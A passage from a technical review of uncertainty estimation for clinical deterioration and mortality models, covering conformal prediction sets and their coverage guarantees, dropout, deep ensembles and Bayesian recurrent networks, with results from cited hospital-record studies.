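A prediction set with one label works like an ordinary decision to alert or not to alert. A set with both labels means that the model cannot separate the two outcomes at the chosen error rate, which is a reason to abstain or ask for another measurement.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, tried this on intensive-care patients with sepsis. They trained boosted trees on the first day's data from one Boston hospital, set the error rate at 10% and tested the predictor on 4,187 other patients from the same hospital. Their counts give the following death rates.

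| Prediction set | Patients | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 2,200 | 3.5% |
| Both | 1,229 | 17.7% |
| Death only | 758 | 52.4% |

Among all the patients tested, 16.5% died, so a set with both labels left staff with roughly the average risk.

Yang and colleagues report that 10.5% of their conformal predictions were wrong, against 34.6% for a plain threshold that missed the same 77 deaths. This comparison is too favourable to the conformal method because it doesn't count predictions with both labels as errors. The plain threshold wrongly flagged 1,372 survivors. The conformal method labelled 361 survivors "death" and gave another 1,012 both labels, a total of 1,373. The same patients still needed attention, but the software had sorted them into firm alerts and requests for review.

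An empty set is harder to interpret. Whether it means that the patient differs from the training data, as Yang and colleagues say it typically does, depends on the score. When the score comes from the predicted risk, a window gets no label because its risk falls in a gap between the two cut-offs. A patient with an entirely new disease can still have a predicted risk of 1% and be confidently labelled "will stay stable". Detecting unfamiliar patients requires a score that compares the record itself with stored records, as in the conformal test that COMPOSER uses to reject them.

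### What the guarantee covers

Let $\Gamma(X)$ be the prediction set for a new case $X$, and $Y$ the outcome that follows. The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y \in \Gamma(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The probability on the left is the coverage of the prediction sets, which is a different quantity from the coverage of a selective model. The guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable.

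If the new window is exchangeable with the 199 stored ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The software wrongly excludes the true outcome only if that score is among the 10 highest. The chance of that is 10 in 200, or 5%, whatever the quality of the model. Even a model with random scores would include the true outcome 95% of the time, by returning both labels for about 90% of windows.

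The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new patients, but a hospital has only one calibration set. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much coverage varies between calibration sets. With 199 calibration windows and a 95% target, the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, so a hospital could easily end up with 92% or 98% coverage.

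The guarantee limits the share of deteriorating patients whom the software wrongly calls stable, but not the share of alerts that are false. For example, at an event rate of 1.1%, 10,000 windows include 110 with an event and 9,890 without. The software may exclude the true label for 5% of the windows without an event, or about 495. If these all become alerts, the PPV is only 18%, even if the model also alerts on all 110 events.

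### When the average hides the patients who deteriorate

The worked example compared the new window only with windows that had the outcome in question. The simplest form of conformal prediction instead pools all calibration windows, so its guarantee holds only on average over all windows. Because deteriorations are rare, a model that never raises an alert can meet a 95% coverage target.

Pooled conformal prediction can come close to its overall coverage target while covering few of the patients who die. A study by You and colleagues predicted death in hospital from first-day data for 106,488 intensive care patients in 82 hospitals, using different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. With boosted trees (AUROC 0.884) and a 90% target, the pooled method covered 89.5% of all patients, but that included 97.1% of the survivors and 15.5% of the patients who died. The method gave an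 empty set to 4.8% of patients. Their predicted risks were near 50%, which put them among the sickest in the data, and software that raises no alert for an empty set would miss them.

Coverage of deaths also depends on the scale of the predicted probabilities. In a variant calibrated separately for patients with and without one chosen measurement on record, multiplying every patient's predicted odds by four raised coverage of deaths from 16% to 59%, and dividing them by four lowered it to 2%. Overall coverage stayed between 89% and 90%, and the ranking of patients did not change. Temperature scaling, by contrast, leaves these prediction sets unchanged.

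Calibrating each class separately, as in the worked example, solves most of this problem. It is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, which applies the method within fixed categories. In You and colleagues' study, it raised the coverage of deaths to 90.3% and kept that of survivors at 89.6%. But it also gave 24.6% of patients both labels, when almost none had received both before.

But a guarantee for patients who die is still an average over all of them. Among patients in the model's lowest third of risk, per-class calibration covered none of those who died, and these are the deaths that staff would least expect. Calibrating by risk group and outcome together raised coverage of these deaths to 91.6%, but it also gave 63.7% of all patients both labels, too many for a ward to review.

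Conformal intervals for numerical predictions can also fall short of their target coverage on the hardest cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) tested intervals, measured in days, on hospital data with a 95% target. When cases were split into fifths by difficulty, the standard conformal intervals covered at least 96.2% in each of the four easier groups but 81.7% in the hardest. Widening the intervals for uncertain cases raised coverage in the hardest group to 90.9%, still below the target.

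### Why hourly windows break the assumption

Hours from the same patient are similar, so swapping hours between patients would change the joint distribution. Suppose the 199 calibration windows come from 20 patients, with about ten hours each. If the model underestimates one patient's risk, about ten scores will be high together. The calibration set then provides about as much information as 20 cases, rather than 199, and coverage can be much further from 95% than the standard deviation of 1.5 points suggests.

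Errors on new patients cluster in the same way. An error rate of 5% per window could mean that the model misses one hour for each of many patients, or every hour for one patient in 20. The second is far worse, because clinicians get no later alert to correct the mistake.

### Whole patients as the unit

*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) treats each patient's whole series as one observation, so the hours within a series may depend on each other in any way as long as the patients are exchangeable. Its recurrent network forecasts a numerical value at each of several future steps. The score is the absolute error at each step, and a high quantile of the calibration errors at that step becomes the half-width of the interval.

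To make the intervals for all steps hold at once, the method divides the allowed error among the steps (a Bonferroni correction). For 24 hourly forecasts with a joint error rate of 10%, each interval may miss only 0.42% of the time. That requires at least 239 calibration patients, and with exactly 239, the largest error among them sets each interval. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) calls the resulting intervals very conservative.

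To set an alert threshold, a hospital could record the highest risk the model gave each of 199 patients in the 24 hours before they deteriorated. If the threshold is the tenth lowest of these values, at least 95% of future deteriorating patients will trigger an alert in that same window, provided that they are exchangeable with the 199. This does not limit the number of false alerts.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) uses brain volumes from 2,200 participants in two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, who were scanned at different and unpredictable times. To handle the irregular timing, it gives each calibration participant one score, the largest forecast error at any visit, divided by the model's estimate of its uncertainty there. The resulting band simultaneously covers a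 new participant's measurements at all visits with the chosen probability.

They tested five kinds of model with a 90% coverage target, on ten random splits of the data. Before conformal calibration, three models fell short of 90% and the other two overshot it with wider bands. Conformal calibration brought all five to the target. The band shared by all groups still fell short for some of them, including Asian participants, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Calibrating within each group raised their coverage to 90%.

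Brain scans taken months apart are very different from ward rounds, and the model makes all its forecasts from the first visit, without updating them as results arrive. The band's guarantee also applies only at the times when someone took a measurement, so a ward patient whose vital signs nobody checks between midnight and 6 a.m. has no guarantee for those hours.

### Adjusting the error rate as outcomes arrive

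Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data whose distribution changes over time. It drops exchangeability and corrects itself from its own mistakes. After each prediction, the software updates the significance level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. With a target of 5% and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the level from 5% to 4.05%, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the level by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 5% however the data change.

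*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* argues that the method also suits series whose values depend on each other, and tests it on electricity prices. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) extends the method by planning several steps ahead, which gives shorter intervals when the underlying forecasts are poorly calibrated.

Electricity prices are published on schedule, so a forecaster soon learns whether the last interval contained the true price. Forecasts of the next hour's blood pressure can also be checked quickly, but a forecast of deterioration within 24 hours takes up to a day to check. By then, staff may have acted on an alert and prevented the event, in which case nobody knows whether the alert was right. Long-run average coverage can also stay on target while the misses cluster in the hours when a patient suddenly gets worse.

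### Leaving out blocks of data

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*, designed a method for recurrent networks that uses the training data for calibration. It builds on the jackknife, which refits a model without each data point in turn and measures the error on the point left out. Because neighbouring hours resemble each other, the method leaves out a block at a time, either one patient's whole sequence or the same stretch of time in every sequence.

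Each refitted network makes a forecast for the new patient, and the method adds and subtracts that network's error on its left-out block. The interval runs from a low quantile of the lower values to a high quantile of the upper ones. It is wider when the networks' forecasts for this patient differ, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, or when their errors on the left-out blocks are large.

Refitting a network thousands of times is too slow, so Alaa and van der Schaar estimate how the weights would change if each block of data were left out. They use influence functions, which approximate the change from the slope and curvature of the training loss. Their theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. The theorem also assumes exact refitting and blocks long enough that data further apart are independent. The fast approximation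 they use in practice has no guarantee of its own.

One study tested a conformal method on 5,833 sequences from intensive care patients on antibiotics, each up to ten days long. A recurrent network used five laboratory tests and vital signs to predict the next day's white blood cell count, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Mean interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Blockwise jackknife | 94.4% | 13.2 |
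| Network trained to predict quantiles | 83.6% | 8.3 |
| Dropout, an approximation to Bayesian methods | 49.2% | 4.0 |

The jackknife was the only method to reach the target, but its average interval was more than twice as wide as the normal range for the count, which is 4 to 10 billion cells per litre. When the researchers used the ends of the intervals to predict whether the count would leave that range, the three methods did about equally well. For a high count, the precision was 48% with the jackknife and 50% with dropout.

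The white cell count is also an easier target than an alert because the laboratory measures it the next day. For a yes-or-no outcome, the theorem concerns the patient's true risk, which nobody can observe, so a hospital could not check the coverage.

### Intervals for vital signs

Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, built 95% intervals for vital signs one to three steps ahead, using minute-by-minute data from 121 intensive care patients and hourly data from 2,485. They measure uncertainty by how badly a second network reconstructs the patient's recent readings, one reading at a time. One method models the joint distribution of these reconstruction errors and the forecast errors. The other uses the forecast errors of the most similar validation cases.

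Both new methods had better coverage than standard conformal intervals on the minute-level data, but their intervals were slightly wider. On the hourly data, which are closer to ward practice, the joint distribution did best, and the method based on similar cases was limited by having only 1,244 validation cases. In one patient, a conformal interval based on the total reconstruction error missed a fall in systolic blood pressure that the new methods caught. Neither new method has the exact conformal guarantee. Wang and colleagues also report coverage as a penalty rescaled across methods, so readers can rank the methods but cannot tell how close each came to 95%.

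*Degrees of uncertainty* studied core body temperature in extreme environments. Its conformal intervals covered 94.75% of values at a target of 90%, while those of an existing method, ECTemp, covered 14.78%.

### Coverage in a new hospital

A new hospital has different patients and measures them differently, so its cases are not exchangeable with the old calibration set, though the effect is sometimes small. When Yang and colleagues moved their sepsis model from Boston to 10,362 patients in the multi-hospital eICU database, the error rate rose to 11.8%, above the 10% target, and to 12.7% among patients who died. The share of patients given both labels rose from 29.4% to 38.6%, so staff would at least have seen that the predictions were less certain.

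Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, found a larger gap between target and actual coverage. They trained models to tell two subtypes of pancreatic cancer apart on 140 tumours and tested them on 150 from another cohort. The models still ranked tumours very well, with an AUROC of 0.961 for the best combination, but four conformal methods with a 95% target covered only 78% to 85% of the new tumours. Coverage stayed below the target even with a calibration set three times as large from the original cohort.

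Recalibrating on 37 tumours from the new cohort, without retraining the models, raised coverage to 98.4%, but the software then referred about 61% of cases to a person. With a coverage target of 80%, it referred only 7% and coverage was 89.3%.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested five models of chronic kidney disease trained on 400 patient records from one hospital in India. The models had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out patients from that hospital, but on 97 patients from Boston, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%, against a target of 90%. This was a deliberate stress test, in which seven of the 24 inputs were missing and far fewer patients had the disease. Still, the prediction sets gave little indication that coverage had failed. Logistic regression returned exactly one label for every patient and was right for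 23.7% of them. The same share had kidney disease, so the model probably labelled nearly everyone as having it.

Coverage can also fall short mainly for the sickest patients. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports coverage below target on two external sets of eye images, and in one of them most of the failures were in cases of severe disease.

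Pooling several hospitals for calibration does not guarantee coverage at each one either. An example from You and colleagues has a group of patients with exactly 90% coverage across two hospitals, but 80% in one and 100% in the other. Each hospital therefore has to check coverage on its own patients, and separately for those who deteriorate. Edelson and colleagues measured deterioration in 4.6% of admissions. At that rate, a hospital needs about 4,300 admissions to collect 199 patients who deteriorate, and more than 400 to collect the minimum of 19. With 19, the software can exclude "will deteriorate" only for a patient who looks less like a deteriorating patient than all 19 did.

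## Adding uncertainty to recurrent networks: experiments on stored records

Conformal prediction works on a trained model without changing its risk estimates. Other methods change the network so that it gives many risk estimates for the same window. The average of these estimates serves as the risk score, and their spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary recurrent network always gives the same estimate for the same record, so the main methods each vary something between runs, such as the units in use, the random start of training, the weights, or the values assumed for missing measurements.

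### Leaving dropout on

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run uses different units and gives a slightly different risk estimate.

In a recurrent network, developers used to draw a new selection at every time step. They also left the connections between successive hidden states alone, because noise there seemed to build up over long sequences. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued for holding one selection, or mask, fixed over the whole sequence and applying it to the hidden state too. In their theory each mask picks one network out of a distribution of plausible networks, and the same network has to read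 the record from beginning to end. The procedure is:

1. Draw a mask $m_x$ for the inputs and a mask $m_h$ for the hidden state.
2. Run the record through the network, using $x_t \odot m_x$ and $h_{t-1} \odot m_h$ at every hour, and store the risk.
3. Repeat with new masks until there are $K$ risks, and average them.

Each prediction takes $K$ runs instead of one. On a ward, the software could store $K$ masks and $K$ hidden states for each patient and advance each hidden state by one step when a new value arrives, without reprocessing the whole stay.

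Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on language tasks, aiming to prevent overfitting. *Bayesian LSTMs in medicine* (Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, 2017) applied dropout at prediction time to medical signals, averaging 100 runs per prediction. Accuracy rose from 98.15% to 98.34% in classifying heartbeats from 47 patients, and from 94.49% to 95.21% in predicting whether 101 patients with brain injuries would die or recover well. Contrary to the theory, they drew a new dropout mask at every time step because this still improved accuracy. When they kept the mask fixed across time steps on the heartbeat data, averaging raised accuracy only from 98.463% to 98.468%.

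Their data splits inflate some of these figures. One dataset came from three newborns and had three classes: normal, dying and bleeding in the brain. The researchers cut the recordings into 134,812 pieces of about three seconds and assigned the pieces at random to training and testing. The network may therefore have reached its 99.8% accuracy only by learning to tell the three babies apart. In the brain-injury data, too, pieces from the same patient appear in both training and testing.

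A better test came from a heart-sound competition, whose organisers scored the models online. Models could output "noisy", which was penalised less than a wrong answer. The ordinary LSTM did so when its probability was between 0.45 and 0.55, and scored 0.778. The version with dropout did so when the standard deviation across runs exceeded 0.13, and scored 0.798. The dropout version also averaged its runs, which may explain part of the gain.

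The main weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, the share of units it switches off. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) lists this among the method's limitations. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby recommend rates below 20% because their LSTMs trained poorly at around 50%, but they acknowledge that low rates give a weaker measure of uncertainty. When developers choose the rate for accuracy, they therefore also affect how uncertain the model appears. The spread can be far too small, as it was in Alaa and van der Schaar's comparison on white cell counts.

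### Training many networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately on the same records with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of the training records. At prediction, each network computes a risk from the patient's record.

This requires training and storing $M$ networks and running all of them for each prediction. The LSTM described below has 6.16 million weights, so 200 such networks would take up about 5 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, which a hospital server can hold. Repeating the training and validation whenever the hospital updates its model is probably the larger burden.

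The number of networks in an ensemble also limits how precisely it can measure disagreement. Suppose half of the networks that training could produce would raise an alert for a patient. The share that do so will usually be between 20% and 80% in an ensemble of ten, and between 43% and 57% in an ensemble of 200.

### Giving each weight a distribution

A Bayesian recurrent network replaces fixed weights with probability distributions. Exact Bayesian inference would calculate how probable every possible set of weights is, given the training records. This does not scale to large networks, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a comparison on pulse-wave signals, notes. Variational inference settles for an approximation. It usually gives each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and training adjusts these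 to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\ln p(y \mid x, w)\bigr]$$

Here $q(w)$ is the learned distribution of the weights and $p(w)$ is the prior, which the developers choose before training. The expectation is high when weights drawn from $q$ make the recorded outcomes likely. The KL term is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. With few records, the penalty outweighs the data and the weights keep a wide spread, which usually narrows as records accumulate and the data outweigh the penalty.

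For each prediction, the software repeatedly draws a set of weights and runs the record through the network. Developers train only one network, but it has up to twice as many parameters as one with fixed weights and must run once per draw.

### Carrying missing measurements into the network

Dropout, ensembles and weight distributions all vary the network but not the patient's record. Gaussian processes can express uncertainty about the record. A Gaussian process treats a quantity such as lactate as a smooth curve over time and gives an expected value and a standard deviation for any hour. The standard deviation is small just after a measurement and grows with time.

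Suppose that lactate on a ward averages 1.5 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that a patient's last result was 4.0. With a common choice of curve and one exact measurement, the expected value and standard deviation $d$ hours later are

$$1.5 + 2.5\,e^{-d^2/2\lambda^2}, \qquad 0.8\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\lambda^2}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly an old result loses its value. With $\lambda$ at 12 hours, the estimate is 4.0 ± 0.07 after one hour, 3.0 ± 0.6 after 12 hours and 1.8 ± 0.8 after 24. Carrying the last value forward, as Kotula and colleagues did, would enter 4.0 each time.

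The software then draws many possible curves, runs the network on each, and measures the spread of the resulting risks. If the risk stays near 3% for any plausible lactate value, the missing test does not matter, but if it ranges from 2% to 20%, the patient's lactate should be measured. This spread is mostly aleatoric.

The method needs one run per curve, plus computation to produce the curves that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. This is manageable for one patient's stay. A more serious problem is that the simple version ignores why a value is missing. In the example, the expected lactate falls from 4.0 to 1.8 only because nobody repeated the test. That lower estimate is reasonable if the doctor saw the patient recover, but dangerous if the doctor forgot the test.

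| Method | Networks to train | Weights to store | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | those of one network | one run per mask |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ times as many | one run per network |
| Weight distributions | 1 | up to twice as many | one run per draw |
| Gaussian-process inputs | 1, plus the curve settings | about those of one network | fitting the curves, then one run per curve |

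### Splitting the spread

When the runs differ in their weights, masks or seeds, the risks they give can be split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The usual method measures uncertainty by entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 at a risk of 50%. With $K$ risks $p_k$ and their average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

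The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty within each network. The epistemic part is the extra uncertainty from disagreement between networks. The next table applies the formula to four imaginary patients and five networks.

| Patient | Risks from five networks | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
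| C | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 16% | 4% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| D | 55%, 65%, 80%, 95%, 95% | 78% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The split separates patients A and B, who have the same average risk. It works less well at the low risks typical of a ward. Patient D has more than twice the epistemic uncertainty of patient C, but all five networks predict a risk above 50% for D, where an alert is best under the costs used earlier. For C, four networks predict a risk below 2.5%, where silence is best, and the fifth predicts a risk in the range for review. Software that flagged the patients with the most epistemic uncertainty would pick D first, although the networks' disagreement affects the decision only for C.

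A measure tied to the decision avoids this problem. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose the decision flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put a patient on different sides of a threshold. At the 2.5% threshold, the rate is 40% for patient C and zero for patient D.

### Two hundred networks and one patient

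Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, ran the main experiment on recurrent networks and hospital records. They used two public databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. MIMIC-III holds the records of 46,520 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, of whom 9,974 died during their stay. eICU covers more than 200,000 intensive care admissions across the United States. Their LSTM took medications, laboratory values and clinical notes as input in one-day blocks and estimated the risk of death in hospital. After an automatic search for the best settings, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed.

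On the MIMIC-III test patients, the networks were nearly identical by every overall measure. AUROC averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003 across networks, and ECE averaged 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A hospital that looked only at these figures could have chosen any of the networks. Yet for some patients, the 200 networks' risk estimates were spread over as much as 57.5 percentage points. This figure appears to be the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, which tends to widen with more networks. A patient's average estimated risk did not determine how widely the estimates were spread.

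To see whether the seed changed decisions, Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own alert threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. Of the two patients they show, the networks agreed on whether to predict death for one and were sharply divided on the other. This shows that seeds can change decisions, but they don't report how often this happens across all patients.

Spread was also larger on average among patients who died, so a rule that abstains when spread is widest would disproportionately withhold scores from the patients who most need an alert. Performance by sex also varied with the seed, and networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women (correlation −0.44).

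Averaging the 200 networks hardly improved the overall measures. AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.864 and ECE fell from 0.0162 to 0.0157. Averaging does make each patient's score less dependent on chance. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) found this in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, using records of 1.58 million people at Stanford. They trained a non-recurrent network ten times to predict emergency admission within 30 days and compared the runs' rankings of patients using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau was 0.931 between single networks, 0.980 between averages of ten networks, and 0.965 between runs of logistic regression. AUROC in their study was 0.911 with or without averaging.

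Their results also suggest that the problem is worse for rare events. Agreement between single networks fell to 0.588 for emergency admissions caused by diabetes, which had only 701 positive examples in the development data. An early-warning model for a rare event such as cardiac arrest could have the same problem.

Miller and Blume found the same pattern in simpler models. They retrained each model 100 times on simulated data and on records from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments. Networks and logistic regression had similar accuracy, but the networks' risk estimates for individual patients varied much more between retrainings. In GUSTO-I, where 7% of patients died within 30 days and the decision threshold was also about 7%, the widest spreads were among high-risk patients. Many of these spreads lay entirely above the threshold and changed no decision, so the patients on whom an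 ensemble disagrees most are not necessarily those whose treatment is in doubt.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Dusenberry and colleagues also tested whether one Bayesian network could replace the ensemble of 200 networks. They tried five versions, each with weight distributions in different parts of the network. The version that did best on MIMIC-III had them only in the embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent each drug, test or word. Its AUROC was 0.861, against 0.864 for the ensemble. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better, was 0.398 against 0.392. It had 7.22 million parameters, compared with about 1.2 billion for the ensemble.

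On eICU, the embeddings version had a slightly lower AUROC than the ensemble (0.773 against 0.787), and the version with distributions on all its weights did better on most measures. So whether the advice to put uncertainty only on the embeddings holds depends on the data. Following it mainly reduces training and storage, because each prediction still requires running the LSTM once for each of 200 draws.

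It is less clear whether the Bayesian network reproduces the ensemble's uncertainty. Dusenberry and colleagues compared the two distributions of risk by eye for four patients. Their numerical comparison used log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened. Li, Rao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* that this measure mainly tests the average prediction. They cite an experiment in which approximations with too little spread scored about as well as a near-exact calculation.

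Li and colleagues tested a different combination on British general-practice records. They used a Transformer, which processes a whole sequence at once instead of step by step, to predict the first diagnosis of heart failure, diabetes or depression within six months. Each dataset held 0.8 to 1.5 million patients, of whom 8% to 16% received the diagnosis. They used probability distributions for the embedding weights and a Gaussian process at the output to turn the network's summary of the patient into a risk. The Gaussian process was not used to handle missing measurements.

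The combined model ranked patients no better than the simpler models did. For heart failure, its AUROC was 0.941, against 0.942 with Bayesian embeddings alone and 0.945 with a Gaussian process alone. Li and colleagues then checked whether wrong predictions had a wider spread than right ones, using a divergence to measure the difference between the two groups.

| | Bayesian embeddings and Gaussian process | Bayesian embeddings alone |
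|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, predicted positive | 0.330 | 0.298 |
| Heart failure, predicted negative | 0.867 | 0.995 |
| Diabetes, predicted positive | 0.105 | 0.585 |
| Diabetes, predicted negative | 0.146 | 0.286 |
| Depression, predicted positive | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Depression, predicted negative | 0.279 | 0.250 |

They conclude that their method captures uncertainty better than Gaussian processes or Bayesian embeddings alone. This holds for Gaussian processes, whose wrong predictions had about the same spread as right ones, or even less. The results against Bayesian embeddings are mixed, and the combined model is clearly worse for diabetes. Its main advantage was that its most confident predictions were more often right. For patients the models predicted would develop depression, the spread gave almost no indication of which predictions were wrong.

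A further option makes the hidden state itself random. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs*, gave an LSTM a small set of learned states. At each step the network calculates a probability for each state, adds random noise and uses the resulting weighted average as its new hidden state. Ten runs of the same record take ten different paths. On heartbeat classification, with ten states, they measured:

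| Method | Wrong predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 1.40% | 0.78% |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.51% | 0.72% |
| Dropout with a fixed mask | 1.51% | 0.80% |
| Distributions on all weights | 4.69% | 0.54% |
| Finite-state network | 2.11% | 0.40% |

The finite-state network had the lowest calibration error, but it made about 50% more errors than the ordinary LSTM. All the ECEs are below one percentage point, so the gain in calibration matters less than the loss in accuracy. The method did better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, where it matched the ensemble (AUROC 0.845 against 0.844), but that test used customer reviews as the unfamiliar inputs to a model trained on film reviews.

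### Which older conclusions survive

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared dropout and full ensembles with BatchEnsemble, in which all members share one large set of weights and each has only a few short lists of numbers that scale the inputs and outputs of every layer. They also built a GRU this way. They report that BatchEnsemble matched full ensembles and clearly outperformed dropout, and that the GRU version predicted time series as well as or better than the alternatives with far fewer parameters.

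They tested how the methods react to unfamiliar cases in tabular data by moving extreme values of two variables from the training data to the test set. On data from California, this increased the prediction error of dropout and of a single network about fivefold, while the error of both kinds of ensemble less than doubled.

| Method | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 |
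| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| Dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 |
| Single network | 0 | 0 |

BatchEnsemble predicted these cases about as well as the full ensemble, but its epistemic uncertainty rose only a fifth as much. A threshold set on a full ensemble would therefore miss many of these cases if applied to BatchEnsemble. On a second dataset, about diabetes, the shift barely changed any method's uncertainty. Blørstad and colleagues also mention that Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found BatchEnsemble inferior to full ensembles on images.

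Lopez-Martinez and colleagues and Miller and Blume, using other data and other models, both replicated the older finding that networks with the same AUROC can disagree about a patient. Later work has also confirmed the advantage of ensembles over dropout, at least outside hospitals. The claim that a single network needing little compute can replace an ensemble is weaker, because it depends on the dataset and on whether one judges by accuracy or by the response to unfamiliar cases. The early claim that Bayesian LSTMs are more accurate classifiers now has little support, because the gains were a fraction of a percentage point on splits that mixed patients between training and test sets.

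### What disagreement leaves out

The spread of an ensemble reflects only what differs between its members. Miller and Blume trained a two-layer network repeatedly on 500 simulated patients. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of its estimates spanned 13.7 percentage points when only the seed changed, and 49.1 points when they also drew new training patients each time. At this sample size, the first span is little more than a quarter of the second, although Miller and Blume call the two sources of variation comparable. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, the training sample was itself only a small source of variation, so an ensemble that varies only the seed may capture a very small fraction of the epistemic uncertainty.

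Networks trained on the same records also share their gaps. If none of the training patients had Covid-19, all 200 networks could give a Covid patient the same low risk, and the formula would yield almost no epistemic uncertainty. Networks that differ only randomly do sometimes disagree on changed data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes LSTMs that predict acute kidney injury and differ only in their random seed. When the researchers altered the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory orders, some patients switched between "at risk" and "not at risk", and these were largely different patients for each network. An ensemble could detect such cases, but it may not do so for every kind of change.

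Researchers cannot check the size of the spread directly, because no record contains the true epistemic uncertainty for a patient. Li and colleagues call evaluating this uncertainty an open question. Researchers instead test whether predictions with a wider spread are wrong more often, and the result depends on which patients are in the test set.

The MIMIC-III patients all came from one hospital's intensive care units, where staff measure vital signs far more often than on a ward, and more than a fifth of them died. Dusenberry and colleagues' LSTMs summarised each day and predicted death during the stay, whereas an early-warning model updates its score within hours and predicts events that follow about 1% of time windows. Their eICU results extend the accuracy comparison to many hospitals, but the figures for spread, calibration and decisions come from MIMIC-III.

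A wider review, *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022), covered 30 studies, none of which predicted deterioration on a hospital ward. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method. Twenty-four of the studies concerned images, five dealt with drugs, toxic compounds or molecules, and one predicted the course of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

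## Attention weights as explanations: experiments on stored records

A nurse can use disagreement between networks to judge how far to trust a risk of 18%, but not to decide which measurement to repeat. Some recurrent networks compute attention weights, which set how much each hour or variable contributes to the score. Developers often present the largest weights as the reason for the score, and some have attached an uncertainty to each weight. Both practices rely on the assumption that the weights reflect how the network reached its score, which researchers have disputed since 2019.

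### RETAIN: weights for hours and for variables

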